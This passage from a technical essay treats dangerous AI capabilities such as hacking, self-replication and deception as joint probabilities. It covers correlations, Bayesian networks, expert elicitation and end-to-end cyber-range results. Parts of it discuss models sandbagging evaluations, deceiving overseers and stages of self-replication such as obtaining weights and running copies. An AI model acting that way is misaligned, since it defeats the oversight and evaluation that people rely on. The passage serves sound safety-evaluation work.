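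Whether to use 0.70 or 0.30 depends on which models the marginals describe, because the correlation must describe the same group. If the assessor starts from the share of recent leading models that meet each threshold, the correlation should come from recent leading models too. Pairing those marginals with a correlation from all models since 2023 would make the joint probability too high.

**Unreliable tests.** Random error in the scores weakens the correlation between them. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models, and

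observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose each test has 50 tasks and models pass about 60% of them. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.07 due to chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across models, the reliability is about 0.92, and a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.74. If the models' scores are more similar, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the reliability is about 0.52 and the same correlation will appear as 0.42. Short tests on models with similar scores therefore make capabilities look much less related than they are.

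*FUSE* has a mild version of this problem. An AI judge scored the harm answers, and its ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.78 with the average ranking of five other judges. If the harm scores have a reliability of about 0.78 and the knowledge scores have no error, the observed correlation of 0.47 between knowledge and harm corresponds to a true correlation of 0.53. This correction is small compared with the interval for the correlation, which runs from −0.22 to 0.85.

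Errors that two tests share inflate the correlation between their scores. For example, a scaffold that suits one developer's models will raise their scores in every domain. The scoring rules can also overlap. In *FUSE*, the correlation between defence and expected harm (which also takes into account how often a model complies) is −0.86, but both measures count an empty response as safe. Similarly, if a replication test required the model to break into a server, its scores would be correlated with hacking scores by design. The two capabilities may well be linked, but the assessor shouldn't treat this correlation as independent evidence that they are.

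Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks has fewer than half of the possible scores. Old models lack results on new benchmarks and vice versa. In Zhu's source, only 96 of 548 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. If evaluators run the hardest tests only on the strongest models, the models with complete scores cover a narrow range of capability. If the analyst instead calculates each correlation from all the models that took both tests, the correlations come from different groups of models and may not form a valid correlation matrix.

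Filling the gaps with estimates is also risky, because it can assume something close to what an assessor wants to find out. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* fills in each missing score using the five most similar models. This is reasonable for describing the data, but it assumes that models that score alike on some tests also score alike on others.

Developers choose which results to publish. If they leave out poor results, models with a low score in one domain drop out of the comparison, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers the correlation. Selecting models that are strong in at least one domain can create a negative correlation between unrelated capabilities, because a model that is weak at hacking only gets into the sample if it is strong at something else. But a developer that trains for all the benchmarks it plans to report will raise those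 scores together, even if no single ability underlies them.

These distortions don't cancel out in any predictable way. For a general-purpose model with ordinary training, a latent correlation of about 0.5 seems a reasonable starting point, with a range of perhaps 0.2 to 0.8. The 0.5 is Epoch's 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, lowered to account for the trend over time. This estimate is a judgement, because none of the numbers behind it come from tests of hacking, replication and deception.

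### Whether the correlation applies to a new model

Even an accurate correlation across past models can mislead about the next one, depending on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that shared ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customer demand for models that can do everything.

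Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds. In Epoch's data, the first principal component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second component was borderline statistically significant. Models with high values on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and some mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

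The author thinks this slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author says this isn't strong evidence, and suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual task that developers haven't trained for and see whether scores on it still follow general capability. Outsiders would find this difficult because they don't know what developers have trained for.

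An AI system's scores can depend on both general skills and specialized knowledge. Reading code, following a long plan and noticing mistakes might help with nearly every task, while knowledge of virology has to come from specific sources. The distinction matters most to an assessor when a developer has done something unusual, such as training a model heavily for one domain or removing hazardous knowledge from it.

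Suppose a developer trains a model intensively to find software flaws. In a deep world, the training works by raising general ability, so a high hacking score is also evidence of skill at replication and biology, and the usual correlation applies. In a contingent world, the training improves hacking and little else, so an assessor who relied on the correlation from past models would overestimate the model's abilities in the other domains.

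Hardy and colleagues found some evidence on this in the Open LLM Leaderboard. Controlling for size, they found that models tuned for a specific domain were 1.16 units lower on the general factor, slightly more than the 1.05 units that a model gains from ten times as many parameters. These models were also lower on the separate factors for instruction following and mathematics. Training in a chat format was associated with a 1.82-unit gain in instruction following and a 1.03-unit loss on a test of loosely structured reasoning. This looks more like the contingent world. But these are associations among open models from many contributors, and people who tune a model for one domain may start from weaker ones. The leading developers also train on far more tasks, and that training may generalise better.

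A model's other scores can help show which case applies. If its hacking score is about what its general scores predict, nothing suggests that it is a special case. If its hacking score is much higher than that, the assessor should treat the excess as specific to hacking and base expectations for biology mainly on the general scores.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to forget it afterwards. If this works, the model may be excellent at hacking and still know little virology, even if the two are strongly correlated in other models. The gap stays in a contingent world, but in a deep world a very capable model might fill part of it by reading papers or reasoning from related science. The models that managed this would be those with strong general ability, and therefore strong hacking skills.

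Suppose the assessor gives a model a 0.30 probability of meeting a cyber threshold. Without any removal, its probability of meeting a biology threshold would also be 0.30, with a latent correlation of 0.7 between the two. The assessor thinks there is a 0.80 chance that the removal worked, in which case the biology probability is 0.02 whatever the model's hacking skill. If the removal failed, the original numbers apply, and the probability of both is 0.19. The overall probability of both is then

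0.80 × 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.043

The overall probability for biology is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.076. An assessor who updated this marginal but kept the latent correlation of 0.7 would estimate a 0.065 probability of the model having both capabilities, about 50% above the correct figure of 0.043. If a model above the cyber threshold has a 0.10 chance of making up for the missing knowledge, rather than 0.02, the correct figure rises to 0.062, and the removal reduces the risk by less.

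In the first calculation, 0.038 of the 0.043 comes from the possibility that the removal failed. A low biology score alone doesn't show that the removal worked, because refusals or a filter that blocks some questions can also lower the score. The assessor would learn more from testing whether the knowledge can be brought back, for example by giving the model relevant papers or briefly retraining it on biology, than from adding more models to the correlation estimate.

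## Using conditional probabilities and expert judgement when correlation data are missing

An assessor who has no measured correlation between hacking, replication and deception can ask a more concrete question, such as how likely the model would be to meet the replication threshold if it met the cyber threshold. A series of such answers gives a joint probability without a measured correlation. The answers have to come mostly from judgement, though, and there is little evidence on how good that judgement is.

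### A chain for three capabilities

The chain in the running example multiplied 0.30 for cyber offence, 0.40 for replication given cyber offence, and 0.25 for deception given both, which gave 0.03. Those three numbers cover only the case where the model has every capability so far. To check them against the marginals, the assessor also has to answer for the other cases:

| Cyber offence | Replication | Probability of this case | Deception, given this case | This case and deception |
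|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| No | No | 0.62 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.100 |

The last column sums to 0.10, which matches the marginal probability of deception. The joint probability of 0.03 is also between the Fréchet bounds of 0 and 0.10.

Multiplying conditional probabilities can give an impossible joint probability even when each factor looks plausible. In this example, the individual probabilities are 0.30 for cyber offence, 0.20 for replication and 0.10 for deception. If an assessor estimates 0.70 for replication given cyber offence and 0.60 for deception given both, the joint probability is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.126, which is more than the probability of deception alone. The 0.70 is impossible on its own, because the probability of replication given cyber offence can't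 exceed 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. If the assessor uses 0.40 instead, the probability of deception given both can't exceed 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.83.

The order of the chain doesn't affect the joint probability. If the chain starts with deception, the table still gives 0.10 × 0.48 × 0.625 = 0.03. An assessor can therefore choose the order whose questions are easiest to answer, then repeat the estimate in another order as a check.

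Splitting the joint probability into a chain of conditional probabilities gives the assessor questions that someone who knows about self-replication or deception might be able to answer, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the first factor is 0.30, and the assessor can only say that the second is between 0.20 and 0.60 and the third between 0.10 and 0.50, the joint probability is anywhere from 0.006 to 0.09, which is nearly the whole range that the marginals allow.

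A Bayesian network is a diagram of a chain of conditional probabilities. Each event, such as the system having a particular capability, is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table with a probability for every combination of outcomes of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). With an arrow between every pair, three capabilities need 7 probabilities and seven need 127. If no capability has more than two parents, seven capabilities need at most 23. This reduction assumes that some capabilities are independent once their parents' outcomes are known, so the assessor has to justify every missing arrow.

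A node can also represent a shared cause. Suppose the assessor gives a probability of 0.40 that the model has a certain level of situational awareness, which Uuk and colleagues link to both replication and strategic deception. The probability of replication is 0.38 with this awareness and 0.08 without it, and the probability of deception is 0.22 with it and 0.02 without it. The marginals are still 0.20 and 0.10, but the probability that the model has both capabilities is 0.034, compared with 0.02 under independence. This probability rises to 0.084 if a later test shows that the model has the awareness, and falls to 0.002 if the test shows that it doesn't. A shared cause in a network can affect just these two capabilities, while the shared factor in the one-factor model affects every capability.

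### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a detailed application of this approach in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two cover ransomware, against small and large companies, and two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

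For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success comes from a chain of events, each a step in the attack. It is the probability that one attempt gets through every step, which differs from the probability that one AI system has several dangerous capabilities. The example is still useful because every step has to succeed and the same AI system may help with all of them.

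The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others). The researchers keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. They estimate a baseline for each from past incidents and industry data, mostly from before attackers used AI much.

The researchers then use two benchmarks to indicate what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They pick five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each step, they ask how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI system that can do all the tasks up to a given one.

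The probability that an attempt succeeds is then

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where s₁ to sₙ are successes at the individual steps and B is the level reached on the benchmark for that step.

Each step's probability here is conditioned only on the step before it, while the full chain rule conditions on all earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because an attack fails if any step fails. That is right if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that every step so far has succeeded, but experts who consider only the previous step may give a different probability. The difference matters more for capabilities, because a model can meet the replication threshold without meeting the cyber threshold. In the table above, the probability of deception is 0.25 given both other capabilities but 0.21 given replication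 alone. Using 0.21 in the chain would lower the joint probability from 0.03 to 0.025.

Conditioning on the benchmark captures another kind of dependence, since a stronger AI system raises the probability of success at many steps at once. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success at a high benchmark level and 0.5 at a low one, and the two levels are equally likely. The attack succeeds with probability (0.9³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.43. Using the average of 0.7 for each step would give 0.34.

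The model leaves out several dependencies. Each step either succeeds or fails, so a break-in that succeeds but leaves traces can't make later steps harder. Defenders in the model also don't respond to better attacks. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. They mention copulas as a way to represent dependence without a known cause, but left them out for simplicity.

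### Where SaferAI's numbers come from

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in a two-round Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five benchmark levels, although the researchers skipped factors whose baseline probability was already 85% or more.

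This took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, fitting a distribution to each estimate and drawing from these distributions many times. In each draw, they take all the factors from the same expert, which preserves the link between that expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives 0.50 for a first step and 0.60 for the next, and another gives 0.10 and 0.20. The average of their joint probabilities is 0.16. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 0.12, because it also pairs each expert's answer for one step with the other expert's answer for the next.

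The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts'. In the ransomware scenario, they were within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could do harder tasks, which makes no sense when that system can do all the easier ones too.

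The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare and prioritise risks. I would also be cautious about any ranking of scenarios based only on simulated experts' estimates.

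### Networks for risk thresholds

In January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a broader use of networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They object that AI developers treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and rarely attach probabilities to them. They want a network whose final node gives the probability that AI has pushed a cyber threat past an intolerable level. In their phishing example, one node is the increase in the volume of attacks, which has four possible states and might depend on how available AI tools are and how well current filters work.

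SaferAI's models follow one attack path in detail, while the Berkeley network is meant to include defences and the wider threat landscape. The phishing example sketches possible nodes and the evidence that could inform them, so it doesn't show how accurate such a network would be.

The proposal usefully combines judgement with sparse data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the probability of replication given cyber offence at 0.40, and the assessor gives this the weight of ten models, as if four of ten models above the cyber threshold had also met the replication threshold. If tests then find that three of five comparable models do so, the new estimate is (4 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.47. With a weight of 100 models, it would be 0.41. The choice of weight is also a judgement, so the assessor should report it.

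A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, which is a problem if hacking skill helps a system replicate and the extra copies then help it hack. An assessor could use separate nodes for successive points in time, but each new node needs its own probabilities.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current risk models assume independence because the number of correlations grows so quickly with the number of parameters. It says this assumption is rarely justified, and gives the example that an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

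The report also warns that modelling the dependence can add parameters too uncertain to make the model more useful. This is a good reason to keep a model small, but it doesn't justify assuming independence. Leaving out a correlation sets it to zero, and in the running example even a latent correlation of 0.2 makes the joint probability more than twice what independence would give.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most. That helps someone choose between safeguards, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a joint probability is above 0.01.

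### Asking experts about dependence

Analysts commonly ask experts how two capabilities are related in one of three ways. They can ask for a conditional probability, as in the chain. They can ask for a concordance probability, which is the probability that, of two randomly chosen AI models, the one better at hacking is also better at replication. They can also ask for the correlation directly.

If the underlying scores are normally distributed, a concordance probability c converts to a latent correlation r with

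r = sin(π × (c − ½))

where the angle is in radians. A c of one half means no correlation. For cyber offence and replication, these answers all describe the same strength of dependence:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of replication, given cyber offence | 0.38 |
| Probability that the better hacker of two models is also better at replication | 0.67 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.30 |
| Latent correlation | 0.50 |

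The assessor has to tell the expert which quantity to estimate, and ask the concordance question about models similar to the one being assessed, such as recent models from leading developers.

*Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people to judge how two quantities are related, using two experiments. Direct estimates of the correlation were the most accurate, the easiest for participants, and less likely to produce contradictions. Familiarity with the quantities helped somewhat, as did averaging the results of several methods. These results support asking for a correlation alongside the conditional probabilities. They provide little evidence about how accurate either answer would be for rare AI capabilities, because the experiments relied on quantities whose real correlation the researchers could check, and nobody can do that for these capabilities.

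In SaferAI's work, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some hardly allowed for being the outlier. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer at every benchmark level.

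Murray and colleagues report a more encouraging result in the methodology paper. They altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending the full set to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This was one person checking the probabilities of attack steps, so the result doesn't show that experts can judge how capabilities depend on each other.

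Forecasters with good track records could replace some of the scarce specialists, but Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether forecasters can judge such technical matters. Simulated experts are cheap, but they are the same kind of system that the assessor wants to evaluate. A model that could deceive its overseers would be a particularly bad source for the probability that similar models can do so.

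### Finding contradictions

Even when nobody knows the right answers, an assessor can check whether they fit together. Suppose an expert gives 0.10 as the overall probability of deception, then gives 0.25, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10 for the four cases in the first table. Weighted by the probabilities of those cases, these imply

0.12 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.135

The overall 0.10 and the four conditional answers can't all be right. Nearly half of the 0.135 comes from models that have neither of the other capabilities, so the assessor might ask about that case first.

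Another way to check an expert's answers for consistency is to ask each conditional question in both directions. The probability of replication given cyber offence, times the probability of cyber offence, must equal the probability of cyber offence given replication, times the probability of replication. With the marginals used earlier, answers of 0.40 and 0.80 are inconsistent because they imply joint probabilities of 0.12 and 0.16. For larger sets of answers, the linear program described earlier can find contradictions that can't be found by checking one pair at a time.

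Software can also adjust the answers by the smallest amount that makes them consistent, but showing the expert the contradiction is usually better, since they may have misunderstood a question. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. An expert who wrongly treats all three capabilities as independent will pass every one of these checks.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers have a simple model for shared causes. A reactor might have three backup pumps, any one of which is enough to cool it, so the danger is that all three fail together. In the beta-factor model, the analyst assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump, such as a flood or a maintenance error, and that the other failures are independent. If each of K pumps fails with a small probability q, then

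P(all K fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β) × q)^K

With three pumps, q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that all three fail is about 0.001, a thousand times the one in a million we would get if failures were independent. Nearly all of this probability comes from the first term, so adding a fourth pump would barely reduce it.

For AI capabilities, the shared cause might be a training breakthrough that brings all of them, as in the earlier example where this had a probability of 0.05. The marginals differ, so the formula needs a small change. Let c be the probability of the shared cause, equal to β times the smallest marginal. Without that cause, each capability arises separately with probability (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is its marginal, and the joint probability is

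P(all three) = c + (1 − c) × (p₁ − c) / (1 − c) × (p₂ − c) / (1 − c) × (p₃ − c) / (1 − c)

In the running example this gives:

| β | Probability of the shared cause | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The only extra number the assessor needs is how often, when the model meets the deception threshold, the cause also gives it the other two capabilities. An expert may find that easier to think about than a latent correlation.

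Nuclear analysts can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but there is no comparable record for dangerous capabilities. The model also can't represent negative dependence, or a cause that affects hacking and replication but not deception. Engineers have extended versions with more parameters for causes that affect only some components, but estimating those parameters would require even more data.

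Weak elicitation is a shared cause that doesn't fit the formula. Its probability in the earlier example was 0.25, higher than the 0.10 for deception, so it can't always occur together with deception. A parent node in a Bayesian network can represent it instead. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added such a node for under-elicitation, including sandbagging, it would outweigh every other parameter in their risk models. Similarly, in the running example, about 96% of the 0.0195 probability of all three capabilities comes from the possibility that elicitation was weak.

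## Testing the combination directly

After an assessor has used bounds, correlations and judgement, the range for the joint probability may still include the level at which the developer would act. The next step is an end-to-end test, in which the model must complete every part of a combined task in one run. A test of cyber offence and self-replication, for example, might require the model to take over part of a simulated network and then get a working copy of itself running there.

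These tests are expensive to build. They aren't needed if a model almost certainly lacks one of the capabilities, because the probability that it has all of them can't be higher than the probability that it has that one. Some combined tasks are also too dangerous to run in full, such as one whose last stage would involve a real pathogen.

An end-to-end test measures how often a model completes the whole task in one run, not whether it has both skills. A model with both may fail because it runs out of budget or loses track of the task, and a model that lacks one may complete the task another way. The assessor therefore has to treat the result as evidence about the joint probability and combine it with a prior.

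In the running example, the assessor gives a probability of 0.12 that the model meets both the cyber and the replication thresholds. Suppose a model that meets both would complete the combined task in 40% of runs, and any other model would never complete it. Five failed runs then lower the probability from 0.12 to about 0.01. If the task is so long that even a model with both capabilities would complete it in only 10% of runs, the same five failures lower the probability only to about 0.07. In either case, one success would show that the model meets both thresholds.

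### Five stages at 80%

Suppose a task has five stages, and a model passes each one 80% of the time when evaluators test the stages separately. If the stages are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

But runs may differ. Suppose the model starts with a good plan in half its runs and a bad plan in the other half. It passes each stage 95% of the time with a good plan and 65% of the time with a bad one. The average is still 80% per stage, but the probability of completing the task is now (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 = 0.44. Failures are concentrated in the runs with bad plans, so more runs finish without a failure.

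Moving between stages may also lower the chance of success. When each stage is tested separately, the evaluators give the model a clean starting point. In a full run, the model has to work from its own earlier output, which may have missing or incorrect information. If each of the four transitions has a 10% chance of ruining the run, the probability of success is multiplied by 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

| Assumption | Probability of completing all five stages |
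|---|---|
| Independent stages | 0.33 |
| Good and bad runs | 0.44 |
| Independent stages, with hand-over costs | 0.21 |
| Good and bad runs, with hand-over costs | 0.29 |

In the last row, positive dependence and losses at hand-over nearly cancel out. An evaluator who sees a success rate of about 30% might conclude that the stages are independent, although neither assumption behind independence holds.

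Small changes in the success rate at each stage also have large effects on the overall probability of success. If the stages are independent, raising the rate from 80% to 90% per stage raises the overall probability from 0.33 to 0.59. If the model has an 80% chance on each attempt but can notice a failure and retry each stage once, the overall probability is 0.82. Stage tests that allow only one attempt can therefore make a model that retries look much weaker than it is.

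### Estimating the whole task from its milestones

When a model almost never completes a task, evaluators can try to estimate its success rate from the task's stages. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed splitting the task into ordered milestones, starting the model at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates. This is a chain of conditional probabilities estimated from test results instead of judgements.

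Testing each milestone separately can be much more precise than running the whole task. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a 1 in 20 chance of success. A hundred full runs have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them will never reach the second milestone. Running each milestone separately a hundred times takes roughly the same computing effort as the hundred full runs. In simulations for *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, the resulting estimate had 9.5 times less variance than the estimate from full runs.

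The post then compared milestone estimates with real success rates on ten tasks, such as puzzles, calculations and small programming jobs. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. The full runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, the model had to submit every milestone correctly and in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

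| | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |
| Trail of puzzles in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Editing a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Two of those seven were only just outside, which could be due to sampling error in the rates from 100 full runs, but the other five misses are large enough to take seriously.

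Multiplying the probabilities for each stage worked fairly well under strict grading, when the model had to follow the prescribed route. Otherwise the estimates were too low, because models could also reach the answer by other routes, for example by doing the steps in a different order, skipping one, or guessing. The study is therefore good evidence that a list of milestones misses some of the ways to succeed, but not that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

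Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues published the results in September 2024 as *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They relate the milestone method to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the probability of rare failures, and recommend adapting other methods for sampling rare events. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a project from the same training cohort, addresses the different problem of predicting agents' benchmark scores from release dates and general ratings.

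In the most direct follow-up, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues asked what evaluators can conclude when a model fails every run at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had such a result for a four-milestone task, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each milestone. They had reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one trial.

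An attacker, or a system acting for itself, can try many times, and the risk then depends on how much progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if every failure sends the model back to the start, the record supports an upper limit of 1% on the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, the same record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

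Both figures assume that a model's chance at a milestone is never higher in real use than it was in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the run. A hidden cause that affects all four milestones would violate this assumption. If the milestones can depend on each other in any way, the upper limit on the chance of completing a trial is no lower after 40 failures spread over the milestones than after 40 failures at the whole task. That limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 0.088 at 97.5% confidence. Under independence, it is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000, so nearly all of the apparent reassurance comes from assuming independence.

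### Self-replication, stage by stage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests self-replication in parts. Its *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations that cover four requirements: obtaining the model's weights, getting the resources to run copies, deploying copies on new machines, and keeping them running.

In results from spring 2025, the best of seven models had more than a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. But if every attempt has the same chance, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten requires a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. A model with that rate on each of four independent requirements would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of meeting all four in one pass.

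The 60% success rate for self-replication in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report also needs care, because it is an average over the requirements and covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early requirements, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to deploy copies and keep them running. An average of 60% across four stages could mean 60% at each, or 95% at two and 25% at the other two. If the stages are independent, the probability of succeeding at all four is 0.13 in the first case and 0.056 in the second. However the stages depend on one another, the probability in the second case can't exceed 0.25, the success rate at its weakest stages.

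That cap applies only if every stage is necessary. AISI accordingly says that, under its breakdown of the problem, a model probably can't replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and even then it may fail to replicate. The first claim has the same weakness as the milestone method. In 2025, for example, all the models failed a simulated identity check, which would have blocked their access to ordinary financial services, but a human accomplice could pass such a check for them. AISI listed end-to-end tests in realistic environments as future work.

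### Simulated network attacks

Cyber offence has the best end-to-end data. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, whose steps McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, an early version of that model became the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

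If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%, and the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. The test shows that the model can do the whole task, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds.

Results on separate skills would have predicted this outcome poorly. The same model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time. With a 73% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, the chance of completing them all would be about 1 in 24,000. A 30% chance of completing them all would require a 96% success rate at each step. The real steps must have been much easier than the puzzles, or the model must have recovered from many of its mistakes.

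A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI describes the newer Mythos version as stronger, but the two versions' results on this simulation don't show that on their own. If both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had completed that simulation before.

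AISI then built harder simulations. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved the hardest simulation so far in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate.

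Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, so there was no list of milestones from which to estimate success. Only an end-to-end test can count a route nobody foresaw, but it can miss part of the combination it was meant to test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended and let them skip an early stage. The network also had automated protection but no human defenders, so the 12 successes don't show that the model could avoid being caught by a security team.

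All three simulations combine skills within cyber offence. None requires a model to replicate itself or deceive its overseers, so their results can't replace the joint probability in the running example. But they show that end-to-end tests of long, varied tasks are practical, and that the results of such tests can go out of date within months.

### How many runs

If a model fails all n runs, the upper 95% limit on its success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n.

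| Runs | Upper limit after no successes | Chance of seeing a success if the true rate is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99% | 95% |

Ten runs are enough to detect a model that usually succeeds, but a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten more often than not. That rate may still matter a great deal if a user can try repeatedly. Even a 1% success rate per run gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs.

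Cost limits direct testing, though perhaps less than evaluators assume. According to Help Net Security, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer could afford when deciding whether to release a model. The runs would have to go in parallel, because running them one after another would take more than six months.

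An assessor who wants to know how the model would do on networks in general will usually learn more from five runs on each of 20 different networks than from 100 runs on one.

### Designing tests for a combination

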